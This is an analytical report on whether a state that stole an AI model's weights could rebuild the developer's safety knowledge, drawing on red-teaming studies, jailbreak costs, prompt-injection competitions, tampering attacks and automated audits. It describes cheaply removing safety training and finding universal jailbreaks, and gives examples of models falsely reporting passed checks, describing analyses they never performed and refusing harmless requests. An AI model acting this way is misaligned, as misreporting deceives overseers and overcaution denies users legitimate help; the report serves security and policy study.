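# Could a state that stole an AI model rebuild the safety knowledge that goes with it?

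## What a stolen model brings and what stays with its developer

A large AI model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run it. The company that trained the model, its developer, also knows things about it that aren't in the files, such as which attacks break it, how it behaves in odd situations, and which changes in training fixed which faults. This report calls that safety knowledge. A state that stole the weights, or a laboratory working for it, would have a working model but very little of the safety knowledge. Whether the thief could rebuild that knowledge, and whether it would take the time, depends first on what comes with the weights.

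Weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of nearly everything the developer paid for. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, lists months of engineering, curated data and millions of dollars' worth of computing among the inputs, and says that reusing a copy costs almost nothing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who make a similar point but say that a thief could use the full model cheaply only in some cases.

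Developers train such a model in stages. The first produces a raw text predictor. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools, and shapes its behavior, including which requests it refuses. Developers also test the model alongside this training. In red-teaming, people or other AI models attack the model, looking for inputs that make it do what it should not. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a single attack that gets the model to answer most forbidden requests in a field such as biology. In an automated audit, one AI model questions the model under test in invented scenarios and a third model scores the answers. Once the model does real work, the developer can also record and review that work, a practice called monitored use. The developer publishes some of the findings in a system card, a report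 on tests and risks that accompanies the model. A thief can read the system card, but the developer keeps the other findings internal.

### What is in the weights and what is not

Post-training changes a model's weights, so a stolen copy keeps the refusals and habits the model was trained to have. It also keeps every past fix made through further training. The thief benefits from those fixes without knowing that the faults existed.

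A stolen model can also easily lose the safety behavior its developer trained into it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the studies on this. In one, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. That would help a thief who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests. In another, Qi and colleagues found that further training weakened a model's safety even when the new data were harmless. A state that retrained a stolen model on its own language or paperwork could therefore undo some of the developer's fixes by accident, and fail to notice because it didn't know what they were.

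These results come from older models, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still describes safeguards that survive deliberate retraining as promising and hard to achieve. It adds that methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A thief therefore could not assume that a model lacks dangerous knowledge just because it appears to.

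Other protections are separate from the weights. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards against misuse lists real-time classifier guards, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report flaws), threat intelligence and rapid response. The classifier guards scan the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful information. A thief who took only the weights would get none of these protections and could run the model without them.

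The developer also keeps its records, which include archives of successful attacks, test suites, statistics on behaviour, logs of training runs, and notes on why each fix took the form it did. These records can be enormous. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. A state that stole only the model would lack the transcripts needed for that search.

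The thief would also have none of the developer's records from after the theft, so it would learn nothing from what the developer went on to discover. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer can neither withdraw access to openly published weights nor monitor their use. The same is true of a stolen copy, so the developer would learn nothing from what the thief did with it.

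A thief may have one way to get knowledge that would otherwise stay with the developer. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on motives for theft, Banerjee argues that weights reveal little beyond a model's architecture unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. In that case, a thief might recover some of their contents by asking the model. The same could be true of safety notes, although the thief would struggle to tell real fragments from text the model had made up.

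### An invented fault

Suppose an agent model doing accounting work sometimes reports that a check on the books passed when the check keeps failing and a deadline is near. The developer notices this in monitored use, in one of every 4,000 long tasks. It first gives the model extra training against false reports, but this makes matters worse because the model stops mentioning failed checks at all. The engineers then discover that one training exercise had rewarded finished reports whatever the checks showed. They correct the exercise and train the model again, and the rate falls to one in 50,000. To deal with the remaining cases, they add a program outside the model that compares each report with the real check results, and they forbid unattended use for audits.

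A state that steals the model at this point gets the corrected training, and with it the rate of one in 50,000 from the first day. It does not get the outside program or the rule about audits, and it does not learn what the rate is or that deadlines matter. If it retrains the model for its own treasury and the rate climbs back to one in 4,000, it has no test that would show the change. If somebody does catch a false report, the obvious remedy is the one the developer already tried and dropped.

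### What "rebuilt" would mean

A thief would have to rebuild three bodies of knowledge. The first is the red-teaming results, which cover the attacks that work on this particular model and roughly how much effort each takes. The second is the behavioural profile, which records what the model tends to do, how often and in which situations, including the link between deadlines and false reports. The third is the fixes, which are changes in training, filters, instructions and limits on use that reduce known faults, along with the reasons for each fix, which matter almost as much as the fix itself.

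How much of the developer's safety knowledge a thief needs depends on what it wants the model for. It needs the least in a closed setting, where vetted staff use the model on isolated machines and people check the output. These users are not trying to break the model, and the thief can often restrict how the model is used when it lacks a fix. It needs more if it gives the model to ministries, companies, armed forces or the public, because outsiders can then attack the model and nobody reads most of its output. It needs the most if it wants to match the developer's knowledge in full, including which fixes failed and how often rare faults occur.

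| Level | Red-teaming results | Behavioural profile | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for a closed setting | Mainly the risk from hostile text in documents that the model reads | Common faults on the thief's own tasks | Limits on use and human checks |
| Enough for wide deployment | Universal jailbreaks and other cheap attacks, before outsiders find them | Rates of serious faults across the expected uses | Working filters and retraining, with tests that the fixes hold |
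| Equal to the developer | The whole archive, including attacks that failed | Statistics from long monitored use | Every fix with its reasons, and the attempts that did not work |

A thief has little reason to want the top level for its own sake, because much of what a developer knows concerns the developer's products and customers, and the thief needs to know about its own. The middle level matters most, because a thief who falls short of it and deploys anyway exposes many people to a model with unknown faults. The legal and commercial pressures that push a developer to test first would not bind the thief in the same way.

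### The record of theft

All of this is hypothetical, as far as the public record shows. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) surveyed the evidence for the *International AI Safety Report*, with guidance from more than 30 countries and international organisations. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, although they knew of other breaches at AI laboratories. No confirmed case seems to have come to light by early December 2026 either.

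A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no state has stolen a model, because a state that had would have good reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee points out that a developer could probably recognise its own model if a thief offered it to the public, and that exposure would harm the state's diplomatic relations. A copy kept inside one ministry might never be discovered.

US agencies have repeatedly alleged a different kind of copying, called distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described it as routine among AI companies, which use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models; Google's Gemini Flash series is an example. The dispute is over distilling somebody else's model against the owner's terms. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors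 of doing this through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six China-based companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It links particular models to particular sources, alleging for example that Moonshot AI used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3.

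If the agencies are right, these companies took a great deal of value, but the agencies describe them collecting a model's answers, not taking its weights. A distilled model has its own weights and, very likely, its own faults. The company that trained it is its developer, so it has the training logs and whatever it has learned from its own safety work. Claude's red-teaming archive would be only a rough guide to Kimi-K3. The archive would apply exactly to a stolen copy of Claude's weights, but the thief would not have it.

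### Could the thief take the safety files as well?

A thief who steals the weights may also get the developer's safety files. Banerjee remarks in passing that an attacker able to steal weights has probably stolen many of the developer's research secrets too. The same reasoning applies to safety files, and seems to apply more strongly because they are much smaller than the weights. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, which works because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A hundred thousand test prompts of a thousand words each fill around 600 megabytes, less than a thousandth as much. A limit that makes stealing a terabyte slow and conspicuous would do little to protect those prompts.

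Safety files are also kept outside the developer's own offices. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at three leading companies involved the same outside testing firm. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) disclose in *AI Security Priorities* that three of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and model evaluation to frontier laboratories and governments. Such a firm presumably holds at least some of what it finds.

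Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, fearing that the breach could reveal Meta's training methods (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). Mercor doesn't provide safety tests, but a firm that does could be breached in the same way.

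Still, a thief who steals the weights may not get the developer's safety files. Developers have to copy weights to wherever they serve customers, and *CloakLM* describes how this spreads them across rented processors, shared data centres and sites in many regions. Developers have no need to keep an attack archive in those places. A thief who broke into one of them would get the weights and perhaps the guards that run beside them, whereas a thief with free access to the developer's internal network might take everything.

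Some of the record is large. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched averaged only ten kilobytes each, or about 1,600 words, they would fill 4.8 terabytes, several times the space of the trillion-weight model. The written findings are easy to steal, but the raw material behind them may be harder to move than the model, and what the staff remember is not stored in any file.

Stolen files would make rebuilding unnecessary if they covered the same version of the model that the thief held, included the testing software and safeguards as well as the written findings, and the thief ran the model much as the developer had. Even an incomplete set would probably be enough for use in a closed setting. In wide deployment, the files would eventually become outdated, because retraining the model on the thief's own data makes the old statistics unreliable and attackers keep finding new methods.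 Anthropic expects the effectiveness of its safeguards to shift as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

Even then, the thief could rerun the developer's tests instead of designing its own, and it could skip the fixes that had failed. This would put it far ahead of a thief with only the weights, which would have to begin by attacking the model itself.

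## Rebuilding the red-teaming results

A thief with only the weights would at least know how to begin, because the steps of a red-teaming campaign are public. A team chooses the harms it cares about, searches for attacks, grades the model's answers, fixes what it can and tests again. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, has documented the first three steps in unusual detail. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four leading companies in the summer of 2026.

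### From choosing harms to retesting

The researchers began with five fields of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. For each field they prepared 72 requests that a model should refuse. The choice of fields limits the results, since testing a model on weapons requests doesn't show how it handles requests about fraud.

They gathered 67 known techniques for the search, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tried each attack on a few requests and continued only with those that did well. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a field.

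Grading is hard because a model may seem to comply but give a vague or off-topic answer. Timm and colleagues had three automated graders score each answer, then checked the verdicts against human judgments of 600 answers. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Franco (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on two Anthropic models and counted a success only when most of a panel of three judge models agreed, because systems with a single judge report too many successes. A thief could copy either design but would still need people who can tell a real answer from a merely plausible one, and in biology or weapons work those people would have to be specialists.

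The developer then repairs the model or its filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, mitigating it and retesting. Retesting matters because a new version can resist jailbreaks better in one field and worse in another. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, two models from SpaceXAI, the number of universal jailbreaks the red-teamer found in biology fell from ten to none, while the numbers in the other four fields stayed about level or rose.

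### Why the record grows

A red-teaming campaign produces a record of requests, attacks, answers, grades and repairs, all of which the developer can reuse on the next model. Software engineers call it regression testing when they rerun old tests to check that a fixed fault has not come back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, describes regression tests meant to ensure that all jailbreaks from earlier testing periods stay covered. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

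OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another fixed set, made up of attacks that other AI models wrote to break earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to test whether Astra also resisted unfamiliar kinds of attack. The archive grows because an attack that exposed a weakness in one model is useful for training the next one and for testing every model after that.

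A thief needs only the attacks in this history that still work on the stolen model, and Astra refuses most of the old ones. Lacking the attacker models is probably a bigger problem, because they keep producing new attacks. GPT-Red, the one OpenAI names, has its own weights, so the thief would have to steal it too or train a substitute.

### What it costs to find an attack

In tests by Timm and colleagues, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers are 95% confident that finding one for either model this way, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. The red-teamer did far better than random search on Grok and Gemini, where 385 and 231 of its 500 attacks were universal, but none of them worked on the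 other two models.

These prices cover only what the companies charge for use of their models, not salaries, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The $58 is an average over many jailbreaks, some of which closely resemble each other. When the researchers allowed for near-duplicates and for the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably, the estimate for Grok rose to between $102 and $206 in four of the fields. In biology, random search found nothing for either Grok or Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for cyber requests to Grok, while the stricter method gives $206. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. They also left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies and cost more but work better against the best-defended models.

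Human experts do adapt as they go. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including long agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The six hours do not include the time the team had spent on earlier models, building skills and tools that a thief's new team would lack.

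The time needed to break a model also varies widely between models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's tests, Davies (2025) reported that this time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months, although the testers eventually broke every system. That roughly matches the 40-fold difference in expert effort that UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives for two models released six months apart. Davies also found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and attributed the gains to engineering effort. A thief therefore could not infer from a model's abilities how hard it would be to break.

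Models that work as agents can also be attacked through the material they read. In this kind of attack, called hijacking or indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants hostile text in an email, a web page or a file, and the agent that reads it follows the outsider's instructions instead of its user's. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held with UK AISI in the spring of 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 invented scenarios, such as an assistant with access to medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to show every kind of forbidden behaviour they tried to produce. Attacks hidden in material the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed to it directly.

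The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 for each success. That figure excludes the cost of running the models and of the staff who wrote the scenarios and settled appeals, and most participants must have earned very little for their time. Each success meant breaking one agent in one scenario, which is less than a universal jailbreak achieves, although many of the attacks also worked on other models. A state could hardly copy this arrangement, because an open contest would give two thousand strangers, and perhaps the developer, a chance to recognise the stolen model.

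The state could copy OpenAI's automated search instead. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. A thousand A100s could do that much computing in about 29 days. If an hour on each chip costs $1.50, the total would be around $1 million, which is small for a state that can run a frontier model. Building a good automated attacker to run on the chips would be harder.

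### What holding the weights changes

Outside testers usually reach a model through the developer's service, where the developer can slow them down, flag their requests or close their accounts. A thief faces none of these limits, and its position is in some ways better than UK AISI's in 2025, when the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the access OpenAI granted.

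| | UK AISI in 2025 | A thief with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on testing | OpenAI switched off account bans and, selectively, other safeguards | Only the thief's own supply of computers |
| A version without refusals | OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" variants | The thief can make one |
| The model's internals | Not among the items OpenAI lists | Full access |
| Filters and monitors | Prototypes, and the written reasoning of the monitor models | None, unless the thief stole them too |
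| Policy on biological misuse | OpenAI's internal guidance | None |
| Repairs | OpenAI's technical teams, in roughly weekly meetings | The thief's own staff |

A thief has a large advantage in being able to fail any number of times without being banned or anyone outside knowing. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened its system after each round. Towards the end, developing a universal attack on the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

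A version without refusals is mainly useful for measuring dangerous capabilities. When a model refuses a question, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. OpenAI gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a copy of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals for this purpose. A thief can make its own. Removing Llama 2-Chat's refusals cost under $200, which suggests that this needn't be expensive, although a frontier model would take more computing.

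Anyone who holds the weights can also test the model by tampering, which means altering either the weights or the numbers that pass through the model as it works, then checking what the altered model can do. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares six tampering attacks with five text-only attacks on 65 versions of a small Llama 3 model that researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology. In one case, the training had cut the model's score on a test of such knowledge from 70% to 24%. The best text attack raised it to 38% and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%, so the model still had the knowledge after the training.

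Versions of the model that were more vulnerable to tampering attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks that the testers had kept separate. Attacks that retrained the model usually recovered more than the best text attack did. A tester can therefore use tampering to get a cautious estimate of what unknown text attacks might bring out, with less searching. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many of these attacks in one framework, with standard tests of how harmful and how useful the altered model is. Che and colleagues worked with a model of only eight billion weights, so the estimate may be less reliable for a frontier model. The developer can run the same tests on its own copy, so in this respect the thief can only match the developer.

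### The filters that stay behind

Part of the developer's archive covers protections the thief doesn't have. In tests of GPT-5.5, persistent expert red-teamers got the model itself to give forbidden biological help. A separate classifier caught the most serious of these jailbreaks, and by launch OpenAI's full system blocked every severe one that its testers had verified. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal signals while it writes and can stop an answer partway.

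FAR.AI's researchers attacked the models through the companies' services, so their figure of at least $14,200 applies to models behind protections of this sort. The bare weights of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would probably be cheaper to break. Davies reported that open-weight models, which anyone can run without outside filters, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, though weaker safety training may explain some of that gap. However, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra with the production filters off and still found it much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, so more of the protection now seems to be in the weights that a thief would take.

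Records of attacks on the filters are of little use without the filters. UK AISI found a set of universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors, and OpenAI used them to measure and improve the monitors. A thief that built its own filters for wide deployment would need a new red-teaming campaign, because those filters would have different weaknesses.

### Which results a state needs

Much of a developer's red-teaming aims to stop the public from misusing the model. A state that gave the model only to vetted officials would have little use for those results, and its cyber units would want the model's refusals removed. A state that opened the model to the public would need the results, but they would not cover subjects forbidden only in that country.

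Hijacking threatens a state in every setting where an agent reads outside material, including a closed ministry that receives email. In July 2025, experts at CAISI found two ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked useless to an attacker. By combining them with a hijacking attack, the experts could take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Because the flaws were in the software around the model, a thief that wrote its own agent software would have different flaws, and no archive from OpenAI would list them.

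Other governments, however, may already have attacks on the model itself. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition in which participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation before attacking, which a real outsider seldom can, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

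The organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to UK AISI and CAISI. If a rival state stole one of these models and used it in its foreign ministry, the British and American governments would already have working attacks on the model that reads the ministry's mail, while the ministry would still have to discover them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so attacks on an older model might well work on a stolen successor. This seems the strongest reason for a state to take red-teaming seriously before it lets a stolen agent read anything from outside.

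Newer models resist hijacking better. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on, against 1,810 selected attacks from its competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a ministry receives far more than 15 messages from hostile senders.

The state would also want to know the model's dangerous capabilities, both to use them and to judge what a hijacked agent or a disloyal official could do with them. This knowledge is the easiest part to rebuild, because developers publish many of the results. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes UK AISI's finding that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The state could build similar exercises and run them on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

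### Why no list of attacks is complete

A state with a few dozen capable people could probably measure the main dangerous capabilities and find a useful set of jailbreaks and hijacking attacks within weeks. The computing would cost between a few thousand and a few million dollars, depending on how well the model resists attack. That would be enough for a closed setting, provided the state also limited what its AI agents read and what they could do without approval. Wide deployment is harder because the state needs to know how much it has missed.

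FAR.AI drew its 1,000 random attacks from more than 100 million valid combinations. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand (at 95% confidence), which would mean 300,000 working attacks in 100 million combinations. Many of those would be near-copies of each other, but a search that found nothing could still leave a very large number of working attacks undiscovered, even before counting the successes that the graders missed.

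FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with all 1,500 attacks, yet before the launch UK AISI had developed one in six hours. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in between, which may explain the difference. Skilled people who adapt to the model's replies may also still find jailbreaks that a fixed list of attacks misses. More generally, Che and colleagues state formally that the worst behaviour testers bring out by trying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model could show.

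It also isn't clear that more searching gets close to finding every weakness. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. The line should have flattened if participants were using up a limited stock of weaknesses, but it had not done so after 272,000 attempts. Some of the later successes were surely variations on earlier ones, so the line overstates the number of separate weaknesses.

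The developer faces the same uncertainty, but it can learn from attacks on its public service and from outsiders who report what they find. A state that keeps its stolen model secret has only its own testers until it deploys the model. After that, it may not learn of a hijacking attack until a foreign intelligence service has already used it.

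## Rebuilding the behavioural profile by testing

Red-teaming shows what an attacker could make a model do. A thief also needs to know how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, for instance whether it admits mistakes, flatters its users or deletes files without asking. Developers build much of this profile with automated audits, and anyone who can run the model can do the same.

### How an automated audit works

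Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity, describes a large audit in detail. The audit starts from a largely handwritten list of about 1,150 scenarios. In some, a user wants help with something harmful, in others the model has a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and others are routine work.

An investigator model acts out a scenario with the model under test, known as the target. The investigator writes the target's instructions, plays the user, and makes up the files and tool results that the target sees. It can insert an answer that the target never gave, to see whether the target continues in the same way. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions the target works on a real but isolated computer instead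 of a simulated one. A judge model then reads the session and scores it on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user, ignoring explicit limits or taking reckless actions.

For the accounting model that falsely reports a passed check, the scenario might specify only that a check on the books keeps failing shortly before a deadline. The investigator would invent the accounts, play an impatient manager and return the same failure each time the model ran the check. If the model reported a pass, the investigator could rewind the conversation, remove the deadline and see whether the model still reported a pass. The judge would give the false report a high score for deception, and a person would read the transcript to confirm it. A thief could learn how deadlines affect the model this way in an afternoon, but only if somebody had thought of the scenario.

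The scores are hard to interpret on their own. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) explains that the judge scores every session on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. The averages therefore depend on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. A thief could compare the stolen model with open-weight models. An audit might be most useful to the thief for comparing the stolen model before and after retraining, to see whether the developer's fixes had survived.

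### The scale of Anthropic's assessments

For each assessment, Anthropic ran the automated audit, tested for particular behaviours, reviewed what the model had done during training, and collected reports from staff who used it.

| | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit scenarios | About 1,150 | About 1,600 |
| Audit sessions | About 2,300 | About 3,200 |
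| Test transcripts generated | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Tens of thousands |
| Transcripts that people read | Hundreds or thousands | Hundreds |
| Training episodes that AI models summarised | Several hundred thousand | About 1.5 million |
| Expert time | "Many hundreds of hours" | "Many person-days" |

Anthropic ran every scenario twice, so there are twice as many sessions as scenarios. For Mythos Preview, two different investigator models each ran the whole list.

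If "many hundreds of hours" means 800, ten people could do the work in two weeks, which is a small effort for a state. But the figure presumably leaves out much of the earlier work on the scenarios and software. The assessment of Opus 5 seems to have taken less expert time, perhaps because Anthropic had already assessed several similar models, which a thief would not have done.

Anthropic also has a faster procedure. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, the company spent 24 hours running about a dozen lighter tests on it. These tests missed the most concerning behaviour that the company later saw.

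The published profile of an older model wouldn't save a thief much of this work, because a newer model may be worse in some respects. Anthropic described the later Mythos 5.1, for example, as a slight regression from one of its Opus models on overall misaligned behaviour in the audit. The thief would therefore have to test the version it had stolen.

### What a thief could copy

Anthropic has publicly released Petri, a simpler version of its audit software with fewer scenarios. It used Petri to compare an early version of Mythos Preview with other companies' models, in 362 sessions per model, and published the average scores. A thief could run the same scenarios on its stolen copy and check whether the results roughly matched the published scores. If they were far off, the thief would know that its set-up was faulty or that it had a different version of the model.

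Anthropic also publishes a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave. To test whether Mythos Preview followed it, Anthropic picked 40 areas in which the constitution sets standards more specific than general good conduct, and had an investigator model run about 25 conversations in each. In the lowest-scoring transcripts, Mythos Preview sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about published virology research, and sometimes gave way when a user persistently challenged its values. A thief could repeat this test with about a thousand conversations.

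A state that stole a strong model could also use it to investigate the model's own behaviour. Anthropic found Mythos Preview far more effective as an investigator than earlier models, because it drew out more surprising and concerning behaviour in more realistic scenarios. Anthropic therefore let Mythos Preview investigate and judge itself, alongside an older model, and found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself.

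Anthropic withholds the full list of scenarios to keep it out of the training data of future models, which could otherwise recognise the scenarios as tests. A thief would have to write its own list, but the stolen model would never have seen it.

Material from real use would be harder to replace. Anthropic starts some audit sessions from real work by its own staff, including sessions where a model did something reckless. It can also place copies of its internal code on the test computer. For Opus 5, it added 163 scenarios built from real sessions that offered a model good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. A state could build similar scenarios from the work of its own ministries, but only after some officials had used the model for a while.

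The thief would also lack the training logs. These record the model's behaviour in reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises tasks and earns rewards for results. Anthropic calls this behaviour "the most abundant source of data" on a new model. In its logs, Opus 5 often gave confident final answers that its own written reasoning didn't support. In one case it guessed the answer to a visual puzzle because the puzzle looked familiar, then described to the user an analysis it had never done.

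A thief could look for the same fault by giving the stolen model thousands of tasks and comparing its reasoning with its answers. The thief would need to build those tasks, whereas Anthropic's review used thousands of existing training environments. The thief would also have only the finished model. Anthropic also tests earlier versions, so it can often tell which faults later training reduced, and by how much.

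### Finding a behaviour nobody has described

An audit measures what its scenarios and scores cover. It's harder to find a tendency that nobody has thought to look for. To test how well AI investigators can do this, researchers have planted hidden tendencies in models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, appear only in certain contexts.

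Researchers trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them. They planted the behaviour in each model by training it either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then used one of two further kinds of training to stop the model from revealing the behaviour when asked.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each investigation, it could write about 25,000 tokens (very roughly 19,000 words) and then had to make ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

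| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of an audit with Petri | 30.9% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The opening words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| A change to the model's internal signals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

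The three best tools all control how the model generates text. A chat service wraps each message in a format that marks who is speaking, and developers train the model to behave well as the assistant in that format. Without the format, or when writing as the user, the model may reveal something it has learned to withhold as the assistant. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) introduced the trick of making the model write the user's next message. The three tools helped Haiku only when a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the answers together.

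A thief with the weights could use all of these tools, though customers of a closed model often can't. Anthropic, for example, has not generally let outside users write the start of an answer for Opus 4.6 or later models.

Tools that read or alter the model's internal signals also require the weights, but they helped much less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes underused a tool or couldn't separate useful evidence from noise. Stronger investigators may do better, since Anthropic found Mythos Preview much more effective than its predecessors. For now, the thief seems to gain more from full control over the model's text than from access to its internal signals.

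The investigator had no training data or logs, so its position was close to a thief's, but it knew that each model had one planted behaviour. A thief wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, or when to stop. Most of the improvement behind the 58% result also came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, on which the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The gains were modest on models that had learned from conversations, and they largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession.

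Having to consider ten guesses is less of a problem, since the thief could test each one with a few scenarios. It could also combine methods, because they miss different things. With Petri's results, the investigator identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a planted concern with animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with Petri's results.

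### Checking a suspicion by retraining

Some behaviours appear only in situations that an auditor is unlikely to reproduce. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check for such a behaviour without finding the situation that triggers it. They briefly retrain the model on blatant examples of the behaviour. A model that already has the tendency should learn to show it openly with less training than one that doesn't.

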